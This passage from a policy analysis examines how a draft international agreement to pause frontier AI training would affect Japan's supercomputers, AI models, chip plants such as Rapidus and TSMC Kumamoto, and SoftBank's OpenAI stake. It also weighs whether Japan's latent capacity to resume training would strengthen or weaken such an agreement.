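| Rapidus | 2 nm process | Allowed | Monitored; further development limited or closed |
| TSMC's first Kumamoto plant | 22–28 nm under the new plan | Allowed | Allowed; sales outside the agreement limited |
| TSMC's second Kumamoto plant | 3 nm process | Allowed | Monitored; new equipment needs US and Chinese consent |
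| SoftBank's OpenAI stake | 13%; no threshold for shares | Allowed | Allowed |

#### Clusters and clouds

ABCI is about 380 times the MIRI draft's cluster limit. Even two of its 766 servers would exceed the limit, because their 16 H200s have 2,256 gigabytes of memory. Fugaku has no GPUs, but it would also be covered because the draft lists every supercomputer as a covered cluster.

Researchers could still use these machines for permitted work, such as running existing models. If inspectors could not tell what a machine was doing, its operator would have to turn it off. The inspectors could also prevent training by restricting the links between chips, but ABCI would then lose its fast network.

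Cloud companies would keep ownership of their chips, and large data centers could stay where they are if inspectors could secure them. Clusters of under 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move into fewer sites. A cloud that only just met METI's earlier subsidy target of 0.75 exaflops has about 760 H100-equivalents, so the rule could undo some of METI's work in spreading GPUs around the country.

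Noetra's cluster has not been built, so the timing of an agreement matters. The draft presumes approval for chip sales between members, with 14 days' notice of each transfer, so Noetra could probably still get its GPUs unless the Council capped production. The draft would let Noetra use them for robots with specific tasks, but hardly for the general model that is its first goal. Training DeepSeek V3, an open model of the kind Noetra has to match, took about three times the computation the draft permits.

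#### Models and the people who train them

Under the MIRI draft, developers could keep using the models they already have. But NII could not repeat its training run for LLM-jp-3 172B (2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP), and Preferred Elements and Stockmark could not repeat theirs for their 100-billion-parameter models (1.2 × 10²⁴), because these exceed the draft's limit on training compute. SB Intuitions' 70-billion-parameter model is just under that limit (9 × 10²³). The Swallow team's further training of Llama 3.3 (1.3 × 10²³) would exceed the separate limit for existing models.

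GENIAC's smaller industrial projects would mostly survive. For a model with 27 billion parameters, such as the one Asilla is adapting for security cameras, the standard formula gives:

10²² ÷ (6 × 27 × 10⁹) ≈ 62 billion tokens

Asilla could train on that much data without telling anyone, and on ten times as much with the inspectors' approval.

Losing practice would be more serious for Japan than losing any one model. Few Japanese engineers have trained a large model, and under the MIRI draft they could not move on to larger ones. They also could not freely share new methods, as METI requires GENIAC's developers to do with what they learn, because the draft forbids publishing or teaching prohibited research.

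#### Chip plants

Rapidus would be a concern for inspectors even with a very poor yield. Four accelerators as fast as Nvidia's Rubin exceed the cluster limit, and together they need eight processor dies. At 0.5 defects per cm², Rapidus would get eight working dies from seven wafers, which is less than an hour of its planned initial output.

Monitoring alone would not hurt Rapidus much, which could go on making chips for cars. The draft's restriction on research into better ways of making AI-related chips is the greater danger. TSMC could keep using its working 2 nm process, but Rapidus is reportedly still trying to make working memory cells, so officials would have to decide whether its attempt to catch up counts as restricted research. If they prohibited that work, Rapidus might never finish its process.

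The draft also restricts the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. That could stop Fujitsu's and IBM Japan's accelerators as well as Preferred Networks' next training chip.

TSMC still has to equip its second Kumamoto plant before production begins in December 2028. The Council would have to approve each transfer of equipment for making AI chips after considering the risk that the receiving country might withdraw, so China could block machines bound for Kumamoto, as well as exports by Japanese equipment makers such as Tokyo Electron.

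#### SoftBank's stake

Neither approach limits who can own shares in OpenAI. The MIRI draft forbids funding prohibited research, but OpenAI would have to stop that research anyway and could still sell access to its existing models.

Investors would probably value OpenAI much less if it could not train new frontier models. SoftBank's debts are almost as large as its OpenAI stake was worth in November, so a sharp fall in the stake's value could force it to sell other assets. Japan could keep its formal link to OpenAI but lose the money that made the link useful.

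### How could Japan return to training?

Under a mild cap, Japan would keep its machines and could train more capable models on them as methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. ABCI can now do about a fifth of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. If methods improved at the estimated rate, then after about a year and a half ABCI could match the result of a 10²⁶ FLOP run using today's methods in the same 90 days, with no new chips, provided its users had the better methods.

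Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far. Japan could prepare its data and code during those months and have a finished model nine or ten months after giving notice.

Leaving the MIRI agreement would take 12 months. During that time Japan would have to send its covered clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to a site the Council controlled, or destroy them. Members would then refuse by default to sell it replacements. Japan would lose the machines that offer its fastest route back to frontier training, and it could not easily buy foreign chips or make its own. It would still have engineers, data and grid connections, but little computing hardware.

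If all the members lifted the restrictions together, Japan would be in a much better position because it would still have its monitored chips. The chips would be old after a long pause, but engineers could start using them within months while newer ones were on order.

Japan could also break the agreement. Monitored clusters would remain on Japanese soil, so the government could expel the inspectors and start training within one to three months. Scher and colleagues accept this risk to let people keep using AI. They say that if governments instead scrapped the world's AI chips and chip plants, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their draft relies on the threat of sanctions and, as a last resort, military strikes. They also suggest that governments could install remote kill switches, which would make a sudden restart much harder.

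### Is Japan keeping its options open?

Japan's published reasons for building up its AI industry are economic growth, security and less reliance on other countries. The first AI Basic Plan, adopted in December 2025, was meant to strengthen competitiveness and reduce the digital trade deficit, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026).

The second plan followed in July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Japan's Second AI Basic Plan* (2026) calls for "AI Sovereignty", which includes resilience to supply disruptions and an industry that other countries cannot do without. That month, Prime Minister Takaichi told the government's AI headquarters that public and private investment should go to areas including robotics, defense and cybersecurity, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

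METI's support for Noetra has similar aims. Chen describes it as an effort to rely less on American and Chinese AI and to make Japanese manufacturers more competitive. The government also plans to include AI in its three main national security documents by the end of 2026. *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026) reports that the documents will set the goal of making Japan the leading AI nation after the United States and China.

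The Cabinet Office's summary does not mention keeping the capacity for frontier training in reserve for when an international pause ends. NEDO's plan for Noetra comes closer, since it cites the risk of foreign trade controls as a reason to build a Japanese model. Losing access to foreign AI is a different risk from being left behind when an agreement collapses, but Japan would need many of the same assets to guard against both.

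Japan's spending also seems to be building latent capacity mostly as a by-product of industrial policy rather than as a deliberate hedge. A government preparing to resume frontier training would want a Japanese training chip and a guaranteed share of the wafers from TSMC's Kumamoto plant. METI is instead subsidising chips that run finished models, and its published terms with TSMC reserve no wafers.

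### Would this capacity help an agreement or weaken it?

Latent capacity could make it easier for Japan to sign an agreement. Finke argues that governments will want a plausible way out because their views on AI's risks and benefits may change quickly, and that a country that feels trapped is more likely to cheat. A Japanese government that could resume training within a year would have less to fear from a mistake or from a country outside the agreement racing ahead.

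Other countries might see the same capacity as a threat. Scher and colleagues are especially concerned that a country could join the agreement, build up an AI chip supply chain, and then withdraw. They worry more about chip plants than chips, because chips wear out or become obsolete in a few years while a plant can keep making new ones. They also expect that one country's withdrawal could lead to others. Japan's planned plants in Chitose and Kumamoto fit that scenario closely, whatever its reasons for building them.

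China would be the hardest country to reassure. In November 2026 Meng Mingming of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told the state broadcaster CCTV that Japan was building a system of national mobilisation for war by making the economy and technology part of its security strategy. This is a hostile interpretation aired by state media, but the MIRI draft would give China a veto over Japan's chipmaking equipment.

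Other countries have little reason to be alarmed by Japan's present machines, because a 90-day run on ABCI or SoftBank's cluster would be well below the scale of the largest existing models. A sudden restart would therefore not put Japan ahead. Noetra's cluster would change this from mid-2028, because it could pass 10²⁶ FLOP in less than a month. Finke gives a very similar example of an event that might lead members to withdraw, in which a country outside the agreement that was far behind acquires enough chips for a run at the limit. Finke assumes that NATO members and China have signed, and Japan is not in that group.

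Declared clusters would worry other governments less than secret ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones, and most of Japan's machines are below that size. Japan has already published the size and location of its main public systems, so it would give up little by registering them and letting inspectors in.

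Japan could also choose which capacity to build up during a pause. Power connections and engineers trained on permitted runs would shorten its return to frontier training by months or years, but it would still have to wait for chips, which would give other countries time to respond. A large idle cluster or a stock of spare accelerators would save Japan more time but give other countries the most reason to doubt that it would keep its word.
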